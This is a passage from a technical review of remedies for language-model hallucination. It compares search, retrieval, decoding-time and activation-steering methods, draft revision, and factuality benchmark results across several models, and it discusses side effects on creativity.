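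A larger search budget can make a large difference on SimpleQA. GPT-5 scored 73.1% with CounterRefine's second round of searches, while Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that GPT-5-thinking reaches 95.1% with web search. The 22-point gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the search budget, because the model settings and search tools differ and some web pages may now contain the SimpleQA answers. It still suggests that CounterRefine improved on a weak search rather than the best one available.

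Huang recommends that researchers report extra calls and tokens, and compare methods at the same waiting time or the same share of questions answered. For example, a method that can go back and rewrite earlier words gets chances to revise that a single pass does not. Researchers also need to report set-up work separately, because shifting a model's activations adds little work per answer, but finding the right layers and strength may take many trial runs. Of the 44 core studies in Huang's review that involve no training, 12 still used example data to choose settings.

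### Who can use each remedy and on which models

Many users cannot choose freely among the remedies, because providers of closed models largely withhold logits and activations. A service that returns the probability of each chosen token supports FLARE's trigger but not CAD, which also needs the scores of the alternative tokens. Anyone running a model with downloadable weights can use all the remedies.

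| Remedy | Access needed | Models in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG or web search | Text | Leading commercial models |
| DRAGIN | Token probabilities and attention weights | Llama 3.1 8B in the 35-method comparison |
| CAD | Logits | Up to 30 billion parameters |
| DoLa | Outputs of several layers | 7 to 65 billion parameters |
| Inference-time intervention | Activations | LLaMA-7B |
| Chain-of-Verification | Text | Llama 65B |
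| RAC | Text | Up to GPT-4o |
| CounterRefine | Text | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 |

The evidence for decoding-time correction is therefore the hardest to apply to current commercial models. Studies of newer decoding methods have mostly used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the evidence on whether stronger models still benefit is mixed. DoLa helped the original LLaMA-7B but not LLaMA3-8B, at least in a competing method's evaluation, while CAD helped larger models more than smaller ones in knowledge conflicts. Settling the question for a leading closed model would require access to its internals.

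Draft revision has better evidence, though the size of the gain depends on whether it is measured in points or as the share of errors removed. Correcting closed-book biographies with RAC removed 61% of unsupported facts for Llama 2 7B Chat and 44% for GPT-4o, so most of the effect remained with the stronger model. The gain in points was 31 for Llama and only 4 for GPT-4o, largely because GPT-4o made far fewer errors to begin with. When GPT-4o wrote its drafts with RAG, however, RAC hardly changed them.

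### Current models with and without search

Few public tests run the same recent model on the same questions with and without search. HalluHard does, using 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. A second model generates follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. For law, research and medicine, a judging system then looks up the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

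On hard questions, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2-thinking also hallucinated in about 30% of cases with search. Search therefore removed about half of the errors for a strong model, but the remaining rate is still high.

Part of the gain probably reflects better citations more than better facts. Without search, a model has to cite references from memory, and a true statement with an invented reference counts as a hallucination. Search fixes invented references more easily than it fixes misreadings. Fan and colleagues found that models with search often cited a real and relevant source for a detail it did not contain. Their judge is imperfect and agreed with human checkers on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. Errors of that size could hardly explain a halving, though.

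They also found that hallucinations became more common in later turns of a conversation, as mistakes carried over from earlier ones. Letting the models reason before answering reduced hallucinations, but longer reasoning did not always reduce them further.

Any remedy has less room to improve accuracy on easier material. Models in the GPT-5 family have an error rate of about 1% on LongFact even without browsing, so a reviser that removed every error would gain only about one percentage point.

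Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored 15 models on several tests of factuality. One asks closed-book questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, another requires the model to use a search tool, and a third checks whether long answers stay faithful to a supplied document. Some of the accuracy scores were:

| | Closed-book | With search | Faithful to a document |
|---|---|---|---|
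| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

The first two columns use different questions, so subtracting one from the other does not give the benefit of search. Comparing models within each column is more informative. Scores across the 15 models varied less with search (60.0% to 83.8%) than closed-book (15.8% to 76.4%). GPT-5 mini trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 47 points closed-book but beat it by 4 with search, so knowing many facts and finding them seem to be fairly separate skills.

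Gemini 3 Pro did much better than its predecessor on the closed-book and search tests, but scored about 5 points lower on faithfulness to a source document. Remedies for errors in summaries may therefore remain useful for longer than remedies for missing facts.

A better model can also make better use of search. OpenAI reports that in ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's. This is a reduction of nearly two thirds, which few of the remedies tested on a fixed model matched. The newer model did not achieve it by saying much less, since the number of correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2.

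### Models that guess and models that decline

Systems that search only when a model is uncertain depend on the model expressing that uncertainty, and strong models differ widely in how often they do. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly that it answers wrongly rather than declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Astra. The rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

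The benchmark's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so it penalises wrong guesses. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, despite getting fewer answers right, because it guessed much less. Its net score and hallucination rate together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

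Suppose a system searches only when the model declines to answer or gives a partial answer. Of every 100 questions that GPT-6.2 Astra fails, it answers 59 wrongly, so at most 41 trigger a search. For Gemini 4 Argon, at most 96 do. If searching corrects 80% of the questions that trigger it, the system repairs at most about 33 of Astra's failures and 77 of Argon's, while searching every time could repair 80 for either model. It is therefore safer to search for every factual question when a model guesses as often as Astra.

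Astra's token probabilities might still indicate uncertainty that is not apparent from its wording, but the hallucination rate does not measure this. A user who cannot see the probabilities would have to estimate the uncertainty by sampling several answers, which can easily cost more than a search.

A low rate also doesn't make a model's refusals a good signal for when to search. The lowest rate on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, for a model with 1 billion parameters. A model can achieve that by declining nearly every question, and the system would then search nearly every time. Refusals can also disappear once the prompt contains documents, as most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's did.

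The rate can also change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A trigger tuned to one model therefore needs retesting on its successor.

### Side effects on other abilities

A remedy may also harm abilities that a factuality benchmark does not test. Huang notes that when inference-time intervention shifted LLaMA-7B's activations towards truthful answers, the model's cross-entropy on ordinary web text rose from 2.16 to 2.41. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the next token. This increase means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 22%, a considerable loss of general skill.

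In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested Chain-of-Verification, DoLa and RAG on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models solved programming problems under growing restrictions and wrote stories that had to meet up to 39 conditions. The researchers measured divergent creativity in programs by the share of techniques that did not appear in human solutions to the same problem, and in stories by the variety of word sequences. They tested RAG only on the programs.

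| | Change in divergent creativity, programs | Change, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification | −3% to +12.5% | about +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | about −8% to −2% |
| RAG | −5% to +3% | not tested |

These are changes relative to each model's own score, and the largest came from the model with 1 billion parameters. The ability to solve the problem within its restrictions hardly changed.

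Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the check questions push a model to consider alternatives, while DoLa subtracts the early layers that contribute most to creative output. They found some support for the second idea. Simple classifiers predicted creative answers better from early layers than from late ones, and strengthening the layers most associated with creativity raised the scores of some models.

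The result for Chain-of-Verification is harder to interpret because the method gives the model a second attempt, while the baseline gets one. Asking for a second draft without check questions might have raised the scores just as much. The programming measure also counts unusual techniques in programs that do not work. RAG was unlikely to help because it retrieved coding tutorials and documentation that had little to do with the puzzles.
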